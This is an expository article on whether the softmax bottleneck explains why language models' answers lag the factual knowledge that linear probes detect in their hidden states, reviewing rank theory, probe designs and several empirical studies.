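# Whether the softmax bottleneck can explain why language models' answers lag the factual knowledge that probes find in them

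## The output layer, linear probes and the gap between them

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it turns a vector of a few thousand numbers into scores for a hundred thousand tokens or more. Because the vector is so much shorter than the list of scores, the model cannot produce every possible pattern of scores, a limit called the softmax bottleneck. Researchers also train small classifiers, called probes, on the vectors inside a model, and these probes often identify correct facts that the model's answers miss. The softmax bottleneck seems like a natural explanation, since a fact could be in the vector but impossible to express in the scores. Whether this explanation works depends on how the model gets from the vector to the answer.

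### From hidden state to token

Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a language model passes the tokens through a stack of layers, each of which computes one vector for every token position. At the position of "is", the final normalization rescales the last layer's vector to produce the hidden state, *h*, which determines the next token. Earlier layers also have hidden states, but the term used alone means this last one. The number of entries in *h* is the hidden size, *d*, and the number of tokens the model can output is the vocabulary size, *V*. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model that Garcia (2026) studied in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, has a *d* of 4,096 and a *V* of roughly 152,000.

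The model then multiplies *h* by the unembedding matrix, *W*, which many papers call the output head or LM head. *W* has *V* rows and *d* columns, one row for each token. The score of token *v*, its logit, is the dot product of the hidden state with that token's row:

$$z_v = w_v \cdot h = \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_{v,j}\, h_j$$

Some models add a constant for each token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that are positive and sum to one:

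$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u=1}^{V} e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that " Sydney" gets a logit of 18, " Canberra" 17 and " Melbourne" 15, and that every other token scores far lower. Softmax gives Sydney about 71%, Canberra 26% and Melbourne 3.5%. Under greedy decoding the model outputs the most probable token, so it answers Sydney. If it samples instead, it answers Canberra about one time in four. Adding 10 to every logit would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

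Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, analyse this step for factual questions using the selection margin, which is the right token's logit minus that of its strongest rival. In the Australia example it is −1. They also split each logit into two factors, the length of the token's row and the extent to which *h* points along that row. A token's row length is fixed, so only the second factor changes between questions. Canberra can therefore lose because the hidden state points only weakly towards it, or because the hidden state points more strongly towards Sydney. Sydney may also have an advantage regardless of the question, and Ruscio and Thompson link this kind of advantage to how frequent a token is.

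Many names take up several tokens, so a model can get the first one right and still give the wrong answer. When Ruscio and Thompson edited hidden states so that the right first token became the model's top choice, most of the full answers were still wrong. It is also easy to make errors when reproducing the output layer. An earlier version of their study applied the final normalization twice by mistake. The top choice under the resulting logits matched the model's own in 16 to 88% of cases, depending on the model, against 96 to 100% after the correction. Such a bug would make information seem to disappear at the output layer when the model had not lost it.

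### Two kinds of linear probe

A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains to predict some label from the hidden states of a model whose weights are frozen. For each label *y*, the probe learns a vector θ_y and a constant, and it scores the label by taking the dot product of θ_y with the hidden state and adding the constant. The output layer computes its scores the same way. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (Yan, Wang and Pan, 2026) sets the two formulas side by side, and they differ only in where the vectors come from. The model learns the rows of *W* from all its training text, and they have to work in every context, while the probe's vectors are trained for one small task.

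An answer probe predicts the right answer from the hidden state that is about to produce it. For the Australia question, it takes the state at "is", before any city has appeared, scores Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne as candidates, and succeeds if Canberra scores highest. Such a probe is simple to build when all questions share a few labels, as in Yan and colleagues' logic puzzles, where the answer is always true, false or unknown. Factual questions are harder because the probe must handle cities that never appeared as answers in its training data. Ruscio and Thompson solved this by training a probe to score the match between a hidden state and the vector that represents a candidate token. They trained it on 1,500 questions separate from their test questions, and drew the wrong candidates from the answers to other questions about the same relation. As a control, they trained an identical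 probe on randomly chosen "right" answers, since a flexible enough classifier can find patterns in almost anything.

A correctness probe estimates whether a supplied answer is true, using the model's internal state after it has processed that answer. For example, a researcher feeds the model "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and the probe uses the state at the end of the sentence to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The researcher repeats this with Sydney, and the probe succeeds if Canberra gets the higher estimate. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained probes of this kind on every layer and kept the layer that worked best on a small set of held-out questions.

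This distinction determines what a probe's success can show. A correctness probe reads the model's state after "Canberra" has been added to the input, so the model never had to produce the word. People can likewise recognise a name on a list that they could not have recalled. A correctness probe that beats the model's answers is therefore good evidence that the model carries information about the fact, but it doesn't show what went wrong at "is". An answer probe on the final hidden state reads the same vector that *W* multiplies. If it picks Canberra while the logits favour Sydney, the difference arises at the output layer.

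The probe–generation gap is the amount by which a probe's accuracy exceeds that of the model's own output on the same questions. If a probe gets 85 capitals out of 100 right and the model names 60, the gap is 25 points. Gekhman and colleagues use a related measure, how often a method ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, and on that measure their probe beat the best output-based score by an average of 40% in relative terms. The size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as output. On one of Yan and colleagues' synthetic logic tests, an answer probe on Qwen3.5-9B reached 97.2%. Among the three label tokens, the logits at the same position were highest for the right label 57.3% of the time. Scoring each complete answer string, the label plus its closing tag, gave 33.3%, which is chance. The gap is therefore 40 points when measured against the label logits and 64 when measured against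 the full-string scores. The additional 24 points come from adding up probabilities along the string, which happens after the model has computed its logits for the label.

### The hypothesis and what it requires

The hypothesis is that the hidden state contains the correct fact, but the model answers wrongly because an output layer with *d* much smaller than *V* cannot express it. This combines research on rank with research on hidden knowledge, including the probing work, which mostly developed separately. Yang and colleagues proved in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) that if *d* is too small, the model must get some next-token distributions wrong. Gekhman and colleagues do not determine what causes the gap they found, but they mention training data, training methods and architecture as likely factors.

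It is hard to find anyone who defends the combined claim in full. Yan and colleagues come closest, calling the softmax bottleneck "one explanation" for why a model fails to output answers that a probe can decode. But their tasks are logic puzzles rather than facts, and they never vary *d*. They also recovered between 9 and 34 points of accuracy on the Qwen3.5 models by adding a fixed constant to each label's score, two free parameters in all, which suggests a different cause. Such a constant is the same for every question, so it can only correct a standing preference for one label, not supply missing dimensions. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) both list the softmax bottleneck as a cause of false output, but their argument concerns contexts where several different next words are equally good and does not involve probes.

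For the hypothesis to be true of a factual question, four things must hold:

1. The output that the question needs lies outside what the layer can express.
2. The loss happens at the last layer, between the hidden state and the logits.
3. A larger *d*, with everything else equal, would shrink the gap.
4. Retraining the rows of *W* at the same *d* would not.

Answering the Australia question requires a near one-hot output, a distribution with almost all its probability on a single token. In *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*, Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether a last layer could express a given distribution, while examining a closely related hypothesis. Some language models predict better when they can also look up the training contexts most similar to each new context, along with the tokens that followed them. The lookup relies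 on the model's own internal vectors, so its success resembles that of a probe, and Xu and colleagues had suggested that the softmax bottleneck might explain why the plain model predicts less well. Chiang and colleagues froze the last layer and searched, for each context, for the input vector whose output came closest to the lookup-assisted distribution. Perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the true next token more probability, was 20.13 for the plain model, 16.92 with the lookup, and 16.76 for the frozen last layer with the best vectors the search found. The last layer could express the better predictions, so the bottleneck was not why the plain model failed to make them. As Chiang and colleagues acknowledge, the test does not explain why the earlier layers fail to produce those vectors.

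This kind of search gives an unambiguous answer only when it succeeds. If no input vector yields the needed output, the cause may be the small *d* or just the particular rows that training produced, so the hypothesis also has to predict that retraining the rows would not help.

Showing that the loss happens at the last layer requires a probe on the final hidden state, but many probing results come from other layers. Ruscio and Thompson count a fact as readable if their probes find it between 40 and 90% of the way through the layers, so later layers could weaken it before *W* is applied. One of their experiments suggests that this does happen. For some facts, one wording of the prompt produced the right answer and another did not, and copying late-layer activations from the successful run into the failing one transferred support for the right token. Because *W* and *d* are identical in the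 two runs, the difference must already be present in the hidden state that reaches the output layer. In other cases, the final state does contain the answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on the final layer found the correct answer among about 50 candidates in 73.9% of the trials that the model had got wrong, although the task was to use information from the prompt, not to recall a fact.

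The prediction about a larger *d* is hard to test, since bigger models usually also have more layers and more parameters. One way round this is to restrict only the rank of a model's output layer, the number of independent dimensions through which it can pass information. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) reports that when rank-limited output layers were trained on top of frozen models, performance suffered noticeably only once the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. For *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), Godey and Artzi trained eight models from scratch with the same stack of layers and output ranks from 32 to 4,096. Neither experiment measured a probe–generation gap, so they bear on the prediction only indirectly.

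If retraining the rows does close the gap, the cause is readout misalignment, meaning that the answer is linearly present in the final hidden state but the relevant rows of *W* are not aligned with the directions that encode it. The clearest demonstrations come from counting. Garcia retrained only the nine rows of Qwen3-8B's *W* that belong to the digits 1 to 9, about 37,000 parameters, without changing *d*. When only those nine digits were compared, the correct one ranked first in 60.7% of cases, up from 13.7%. Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, in *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, report that a small correction to *W* raised single-digit counting accuracy by up to 80% across six models. Despite its title, their paper is about misaligned rows, not a shortage of dimensions. At least part of the counting failure is therefore of a kind that the hypothesis rules out. But when generating answers freely,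 Garcia's retrained model gave the correct count 0% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the original. Garcia attributes part of that failure to how attention, earlier in the network, routes the count to the position where the answer has to appear.

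## What studies of hidden factual knowledge compare

Most of the evidence that language models hold facts their answers miss comes from correctness probes, which read a state the model computes after it is given the answer. *Inside-Out* is the most careful study of this kind, and how it measures the gap between what probes find and what models answer determines how much is left for the softmax bottleneck to explain.

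Gekhman and colleagues put about 1,700 closed-book questions, with no documents to consult, to each of three open-weight models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The questions covered four relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts: whom a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. Each question has a single right answer that is hard to guess. They excluded capital cities because there are only about 200, and a model can do fairly well by naming a prominent one.

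### Scoring knowledge by ranking answers

A single answer is a poor measure of a model's factual knowledge, because rewording the question or sampling again can change the answer. Gekhman and colleagues therefore examined how a model ranks many candidate answers to each question. They took the greedy answer and sampled another 1,000 at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A separate language model, Qwen2.5 14B, compared each candidate with the reference answer and marked it right or wrong. For the 64% of questions where the samples didn't include the reference answer, the researchers added it by hand.

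A scoring method then gives every candidate a number. The measure K is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer gets the higher number:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

K* is stricter. It equals 1 if the method orders every pair correctly, and 0 otherwise.

Three of the scoring methods use only the model's output probabilities. Answer probability is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the answer, and a variant corrects for length. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "A" when the prompt contains the question and a proposed answer and asks for "A" if the answer is correct or "B" if it is not. The remaining method is the correctness probe.

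In one example, Gemma is asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Two of the six candidate answers were right and four were wrong, which gives eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
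| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Answer probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong candidate except "BMW" and ranks "Volvo Buses" last, so it orders three of the eight pairs correctly. P(True) orders five correctly. It gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and a tie does not count as correct. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, so its K* is 1. However, its scores are so low that an acceptance threshold of 0.5 would reject all six answers, including the correct ones, and it scores "Volvo" only 0.015 above "BMW Group". K depends only on the order of the scores, so the size of that gap does not affect it.

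The probe had a higher K than the best output-based score for every model and relation, and all twelve differences were statistically significant. The relative gap averaged 40% but varied widely between models, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The overall average implies about 49% for Mistral, because each model contributes the same four relations. A relative gap of 40% could mean, for example, that K rises from 0.50 to 0.70.

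A large gap in K does not guarantee much better answers. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to pick one of the 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% under greedy decoding to 23.7%. Gemma, with the largest gap in K, improved least, from 22.7% to 23.7%, while Llama rose from 22.1% to 25.4%. K depends on how every pair is ranked, but picking an answer depends only on which candidate ranks first.

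### The state before the answer and the state after it

Gekhman and colleagues do not report which layer their probe used for any of the models, but the token position is clearer. The input is the question followed by the candidate answer, formatted as if the model had just written it. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) lists this probe among those that read the final token of an answer. So in the bus example, the probe reads the state at the end of "Volvo Buses", from whichever layer worked best.

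The model's own answer starts from a different state. Let *h*(q) be the final hidden state at the end of the question, and *h*_ℓ(q, a) the state in layer ℓ after the candidate answer *a*. The two calculations are:

$$p(\cdot \mid q) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,h(q)\big), \qquad s(q,a) = \sigma\big(\theta \cdot h_\ell(q,a) + b\big)$$

The first gives the probabilities of the answer's opening token. The second gives the probe's score, where θ and *b* are the probe's learned parameters and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The softmax bottleneck limits the first calculation, but the probe's score involves neither *W* nor *h*(q). If the answer has several tokens, *W* also acts on the state after each token except the last, so the limit applies at every step of generating the answer. If the probe uses the last layer, *W* also acts on the state it reads, but only to predict what comes after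 the answer.

The hidden state after the answer can hold information that the state at the end of the question lacks. Suppose that a model's training text included an article about Volvo Buses that listed the B58 among its products, but no text that mentioned the B58 first and then named its maker. With "Volvo Buses" in the input, the model's layers could retrieve that list and find a match. Given only "B58", they might instead retrieve the engine of the same name. The state at the end of the question would then not contain the right company, and the model would miss the answer even if *d* were as large as *V*. The probe would still rank "Volvo Buses" first. Nothing in *Inside-Out* distinguishes this case from one in which *h*(q) contains the answer and the output layer fails to express it.

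Orgad and colleagues measured how much a probe's performance depends on which token it reads. They let four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, answer freely on ten datasets, and trained linear probes to detect which answers were wrong. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a probe at the end of the question reached 0.76 for the instruction-tuned Mistral model. A probe at the last token of the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, reached 0.85. For Llama, the two probes reached 0.77 and 0.83. The best score based on the model's output, that of the lowest-scoring token in the answer, reached 0.75 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama, so the answer-token probe beat it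 by only 0.04 for Llama.

The probe that reaches an AUC of 0.76 before the model has written anything predicts whether the model will be right, not what the right answer is. Orgad and colleagues interpret this early signal as information about the model's general ability to answer the question. A hidden state could indicate that the question is about an obscure vehicle, and that the model is therefore likely to get it wrong, without containing the name of any company. Showing that the answer is present requires a probe that predicts the answer itself.

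### P(True) divides the gap in two

P(True) beat the other output-based scores in all twelve comparisons, so the headline 40% is the probe's lead over P(True). The probe's lead over answer probability, which is closer to what "the model's answers" suggests, combines its lead over P(True) with P(True)'s lead over answer probability. Gekhman and colleagues note that Llama's gap is small because its P(True) is good, and that its other two output-based scores trail the probe by considerably more.

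P(True) uses the same unembedding matrix as every other output. It needs only two of the rows, and Gekhman and colleagues apply the softmax to those two alone. The score therefore depends on a single difference:

$$z_A - z_B = (w_A - w_B) \cdot h$$

This difference can take any value as long as the rows for "A" and "B" are not identical, even with a hidden size of one. The softmax bottleneck therefore cannot prevent P(True) from ordering the candidates correctly, so it can't account for the 40%.

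P(True)'s lead over answer probability also needs an explanation, since *W* and *d* are the same for both. With P(True), the candidate is in the prompt, so the model only has to recognise it. Different wordings of an answer also have to share probability. "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" compete with each other as well as with "BMW", whereas P(True) can be above 0.9 for both. The way Gekhman and colleagues assembled the candidates also puts answer probability at a disadvantage. The model generated all the wrong candidates, but in 64% of cases it didn't generate the reference answer, which had to be added to the list. These differences would remain whatever the value of *d*.

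Both the probe and P(True) are given the candidate answer, so its presence cannot explain the probe's lead. The prompt does not seem to matter much either, because Gekhman and colleagues got similar results in early experiments when they trained the probe on the text of the P(True) prompt. The remaining difference is how each method reads the model's internal states. The probe can use any layer, and its directions were fitted to 2,000 labelled questions about these four relations. P(True) has to use the last layer and the output-matrix rows for "A" and "B" learned in general training. In the bus example, P(True) gives four of the six candidates more than 0.9, which suggests that it separates plausible from implausible companies better than right from wrong ones. Either information loss in the late layers or readout misalignment would produce this pattern.

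The gap has appeared in two-way choices from the start. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared the outputs of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with linear probes on the last layer's state after the answer. The probes were more accurate in all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 20.6 percentage points. The largest gap came on CREAK, a set of true and false statements, where GPT-J's output was right 50.4% of the time and the probe 71.0%. The rank limit was no obstacle on this task, because the output only had to favour "true" over "false" or the reverse. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per experiment and thought better prompts probably exist, especially for CREAK. GPT-J's result there was no better than guessing, which fits that view.

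They argued that much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that a probe's confidence matched how often it was right more closely than the output's did. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong were rare outside CREAK. The two methods also made different mistakes. In four of the six comparisons, a weighted average of probe and output was more accurate than the probe alone, so in those cases the output contained information that the probe had missed.

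### Answers that 1,000 samples never contained

For 56% of the questions in *Inside-Out*, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the samples were all wrong but the probe ranked the reference answer, added by hand, above every wrong candidate. A stricter count required that no correct wording appeared in the samples, that the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, and that K* was 1. On average, 7.2% of questions met all three conditions. The Volvo question did not meet them, because the model produced "Volvo", though never "Volvo Buses".

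If the reference answer had always been among the candidates, choosing with the probe would have raised average accuracy from 23.7% to 32.0%. Gekhman and colleagues present its absence from some sets of candidates as a limitation of how models generate text, and they call for research on decoding, the procedure that turns probabilities into words. At temperature 1, however, sampling follows the probabilities that the output layer computes, so if the right answer never appears, the output layer gave it a low probability.

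The bottleneck hypothesis is most relevant to questions on which the model never produces the right answer. On other questions, the model often produces the right answer some of the time, so its output layer can evidently express it. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and had a probe choose one. This raised accuracy on every task they tried, and by 30 to 40 points for some types of question, such as those where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once. They defined these types by how often the model was right, so the figures show where a probe helps most, not how much it helps overall. The output layer had already produced every answer the probe chose. It may have been unable to make those answers more likely, but the experiment gives no reason to think so.

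Showing that the softmax bottleneck explains the never-sampled answers would require evidence that the hidden state at the end of the question contained the right name, and that no hidden state there would have let *W* favour it. *Inside-Out* tests neither condition. Its probe reads the state after the name, and Gekhman and colleagues did not search for a hidden state that would have produced the missing answer. Chiang and colleagues did run that kind of search for their lookup-assisted distributions.

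Chance can also explain why an answer never appears. An answer with a probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 samples. A five-token name has about that probability if the model gives each token about 25%, and many names of authors and spouses are at least that long. An answer that is missing from the text may still leave traces in the logits. On questions about images, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, used the model's highest logits to recover details that its one-word answers left out.

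### Facts known to be in the training data

A model may get a fact wrong because it never learned it, and *Inside-Out* cannot check this directly. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. They generated multiple-choice questions from passages in that text and compared frequently mentioned entities with rare ones, which appear exactly once in the pretraining corpus. For the rare entities, they report 84% for what a probe detects inside the models and 54% for the models' own answers.

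The 84% is the average probability that a linear probe gave to correct answers, whereas the 54% is how often the 7-billion-parameter model chose the right option. A second classifier in the same study allows a fairer comparison. It scores each of the four options using the model's hidden state after the question and that option, then chooses the option with the highest score.

| Model size | Entities | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy | Gap in points |
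|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | rare | 53.6% | 75.7% | 22.1 |
| 13B | rare | 60.9% | 77.5% | 16.5 |
| 32B | rare | 68.2% | 79.4% | 11.1 |
| 7B | frequent | 86.5% | 90.8% | 4.2 |
| 13B | frequent | 87.7% | 91.3% | 3.6 |
| 32B | frequent | 92.2% | 93.0% | 0.8 |

The gap on rare facts is half as large in the 32B model as in the 7B model, and there is little gap on frequent facts at any size. Some of the gap comes from the scoring. The model's accuracy is an average over eleven answers, ten of them sampled at random, whereas the classifier chooses once. On rare entities, the 7B model's most common choice accounted for only 74% of its answers, so random sampling alone will have lowered its accuracy somewhat.

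The rank limit cannot have held back the smaller models on this test, even though larger models usually have a larger *d*. The prompt listed four options, and the model only had to name a letter. Four logits are far fewer than the thousands of dimensions that these models have.

Ye and colleagues also asked the models to judge their own answers, much as P(True) does, and found that verification is not always easier than answering. On questions from academic text, the 7B model chose the right option 75.5% of the time, but its verdicts on its own answers were correct only 28.0% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the 32B model. A verdict is a choice between two letters, so the softmax bottleneck cannot explain the 7B model's poor judgement either.

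### What a probe learns from its labels

A probe learns from labelled examples, while the model's output usually gets none, so the probe might learn the answers from its labels instead of finding them in the model. It could hardly do this for marriages, where the right answer to one question is almost never the right answer to another, and the probe in *Inside-Out* still scored highest there. The risk is greater for manufacturers and record labels, since one company can be the right answer to many questions and a probe might learn to favour it. Gekhman and colleagues removed training questions that also appeared in the test set, and for marriages they made sure that nobody in the training questions was an answer in the test, or the reverse. They report no control probe trained on random labels, like the one Ruscio and Thompson used.

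A probe may also learn something other than correctness. If the wrong answers in its training data are made up, they are often text to which the model assigns low probability, and the probe can succeed by recognising unlikely text. If they are the model's own mistakes, most come from questions that the model cannot answer, and the probe can succeed by recognising such questions. Gekhman and colleagues avoided both problems by training only on questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding, and pairing each correct answer with a wrong one that the same model gave at a higher temperature. They also rank answers within each question, because recognising that an answer is wrong does not require knowing the right one.

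In *LUMOS*, Ye and colleagues collected questions about events after March 25, 2025, the cutoff they set for OLMo 2. On one set, the linear probe gave correct answers an average score of 81 to 83, about as high as for web facts in the training text, although the models' accuracy was between 48% and 61%. On another set of recent questions, the probe's average was between 42 and 56. The researchers acknowledge that a model may be able to answer some of the questions from older knowledge. Otherwise, the probe must be responding to something besides a stored fact, such as how plausible the answer is. Either way, a high probe score is weak evidence that a model memorised a particular fact.

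Probes also depend on labels from a task similar to the one they are tested on. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it seldom did better than a score computed from the output logits alone. It transferred best between tasks that require similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions.

The fairest comparison lets the model's output learn from examples, as the probe does. Liu and colleagues did this by fine-tuning GPT2-XL on correct question–answer pairs. The probe on the original model was still 1.7 points more accurate on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. But the fine-tuned model's output was more accurate than the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and by 4.0 on CREAK. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not *d* or *V*, so the output overtook the probe on those two datasets without additional dimensions.

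## The rank limit on next-token distributions

The softmax bottleneck can explain the lag only if answering a factual question requires an output that the last layer cannot produce. The theorem in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* is the main reason to think such outputs exist. It concerns many contexts at once and can be proved with little more than the formulas for logits and softmax.

### Why the outputs have limited rank

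Suppose a model processes *N* different contexts. Stack the hidden states as the rows of a matrix *H*, with *N* rows and *d* columns. One multiplication then gives the logits of every token in every context:

$$Z = H W^{\top}$$

*Z* has *N* rows and *V* columns. Each row is a weighted sum of the *d* columns of *W*, and the hidden state supplies the weights. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of lists of numbers whose weighted sums can produce all its rows. The rank of *Z* is therefore at most *d*, no matter how many contexts there are or how large the vocabulary is.

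Softmax raises this limit by only one. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives:

$$\log p_{n,v} = z_{n,v} - c_n, \qquad c_n = \log \sum_{u=1}^{V} e^{z_{n,u}}$$

In *Sigsoftmax*, Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018) trace the rank limit to the exponential in softmax. The logarithm undoes the exponential, so a model's log-probabilities are its logits minus a constant *c*_n, which differs between contexts but is the same for every token within a context. Subtracting it amounts to adding a multiple of a list of ones, so the matrix of log-probabilities has rank at most *d* + 1. If the output layer also adds a constant for each token, those constants form another list and the limit becomes *d* + 2. Kanai and colleagues trained models with such constants and a *d* of 400, and measured a rank of exactly 402 on two datasets, with vocabularies of 10,000 and 33,278 words.

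Qwen3-8B has 4,096 dimensions and no bias term in its output layer, so its rank limit is 4,097. In any set of 4,098 contexts, at least one context's vector of log-probabilities over the roughly 152,000 tokens must be a weighted sum of the other contexts' vectors.

### What Yang and colleagues proved

Yang and colleagues compared the model's outputs with a matrix *A* that holds the true log-probabilities, one row per context and one column per token. They assumed that every token has a probability above zero in every context, so that all the logarithms are finite. Because softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, the model matches the true distributions exactly if *Z* equals *A* after adding some constant to each row, and only then. Shifts of this kind change the rank of a matrix by at most one. An exact match thus requires *Z* to have a rank of at least rank(*A*) −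 1, but the rank of *Z* cannot exceed *d*. Their corollary follows:

$$\text{If } d < \mathrm{rank}(A) - 1, \text{ some context } c \text{ has } P_{\text{model}}(\cdot \mid c) \neq P_{\text{true}}(\cdot \mid c)$$

This limit holds for any weights and any design of the earlier layers, so a deeper network with the same *d* has the same limit. Yang and colleagues also proved a converse, that if *d* is at least the lowest rank that *A* can have after such shifts, and the earlier layers can compute any function, some setting of the weights matches every distribution exactly.

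The corollary applies to language only if *A* has a high rank, and they hypothesized that it does. They pointed out that "north" often precedes "korea" in news about international politics but rarely does in a textbook on US domestic history. They also argued that a low rank would mean that a few hundred basic meanings could generate all the others, and that linguists know of no such set. They considered a rigorous proof difficult, if possible at all, because nobody has access to the true distribution.

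The hypothesis is probably true, because tiny random changes to the entries of a low-rank matrix almost always give it full rank. But the conclusion is weak for the same reason. The corollary guarantees an error in at least one context, and that error could be a difference in the ninth decimal place of one token's probability.

### One dimension and three tokens

A model with *d* = 1 and three tokens is small enough to work out by hand. Let the rows of *W* for tokens A, B and C be −1, 0 and 1. The hidden state is a single number *h*, so the logits are −*h*, 0 and *h*. These are some of the distributions that the model can produce:

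| *h* | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| −1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

The logit of B is always halfway between the other two, which gives a simple rule for what the model can reach:

$$p_B^2 = p_A\, p_C$$

The reachable distributions are exactly those with positive probabilities that obey this rule. B can never rank above both A and C, because if *p*_B were larger than both *p*_A and *p*_C, its square would be larger than their product. At best, B ties with them at a third each, when *h* is 0.

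Now suppose that the true distribution in some context breaks the rule. Models train by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability that they give to the true next token. Ganea, Gelly and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities*, showed that the best output under this measure has the same average row of *W* as the target, weighting each token's row by its probability. Applying this to three targets gives:

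| Target (A, B, C) | Average row | Best output (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | −0.6 | 68%, 24%, 8% |
| 45%, 10%, 45% | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% |

The model fails to match any of these targets exactly, but the consequences differ. With the first target, it still ranks the tokens in the right order, so greedy decoding gives the right answer. With the second, it cannot favour A and C without also raising B. Chang and McCallum describe this kind of failure in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*. Only the third resembles the failure the hypothesis requires, because the true answer is B and no hidden state puts B first.

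B cannot be the most likely token because its row lies between the other two. Adding a second dimension and placing the three rows at the corners of a triangle would make every distribution with positive probabilities reachable. Adding a constant of 2 to B's logit also lets B win, with 79% of the probability at *h* = 0, though the hidden state still has only one dimension. Rank alone therefore doesn't determine whether B can win. Whether a real answer token is limited in the same way as B, or can receive nearly all the probability, depends on how the rows of *W* are arranged in thousands of dimensions.

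Ganea and colleagues give another reason why exact matching is a poor guide to the top token. Suppose a token's true probability is one in a billion and the model gives it one in ten billion. The error in its log-probability is about 2.3, the same as if the model had given 5% to a token whose true probability was 50%. Only the second error is likely to change an answer. In almost any context, nearly all of the vocabulary makes no sense, so most entries in *A* describe tokens that the model should never output. A model can get many of these entries wrong and still rank the right token first.

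### Output layers with higher rank

Yang and colleagues proposed an output layer called a mixture of softmaxes, which computes several softmax distributions from the same context and takes a weighted average of them:

$$p_v = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \frac{e^{w_v \cdot h_k}}{\sum_{u=1}^{V} e^{w_u \cdot h_k}}$$

Each of the *K* components has its own vector *h*_k, computed from the network's last layer, and the weights π_k sum to one. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials does not simplify the way the logarithm of a single exponential does, so the rank can far exceed *d*. The averaging has to happen after the softmax, because averaging the vectors *h*_k first gives a single vector, and the original rank limit applies again. That version, called a mixture of contexts, served as a control.

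They tested these layers on LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were then standard for language modelling, with a *d* of a few hundred. On Penn Treebank, a small dataset with a vocabulary of 10,000, the measured ranks were 400 for softmax, 280 for the mixture of contexts and 9,981 for the mixture of softmaxes. The first two ranks equalled the models' *d*. Test perplexity fell from 57.3 for the best earlier model of the same kind to 54.4 for the mixture of softmaxes. On the much larger 1B Word dataset, it fell from 42.8 to 37.1 with slightly fewer parameters. Training usually took two to three times as long with the mixture of softmaxes.

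Two further results suggested that rank was responsible. On Penn Treebank, increasing the number of components from three to 15 raised the rank from 6,467 to 9,981 and lowered perplexity from 58.6 to 56.0. And the mixture brought no gain when a model predicted characters instead of words. The bottleneck doesn't arise there, because a character vocabulary has only a few dozen entries, fewer than *d*.

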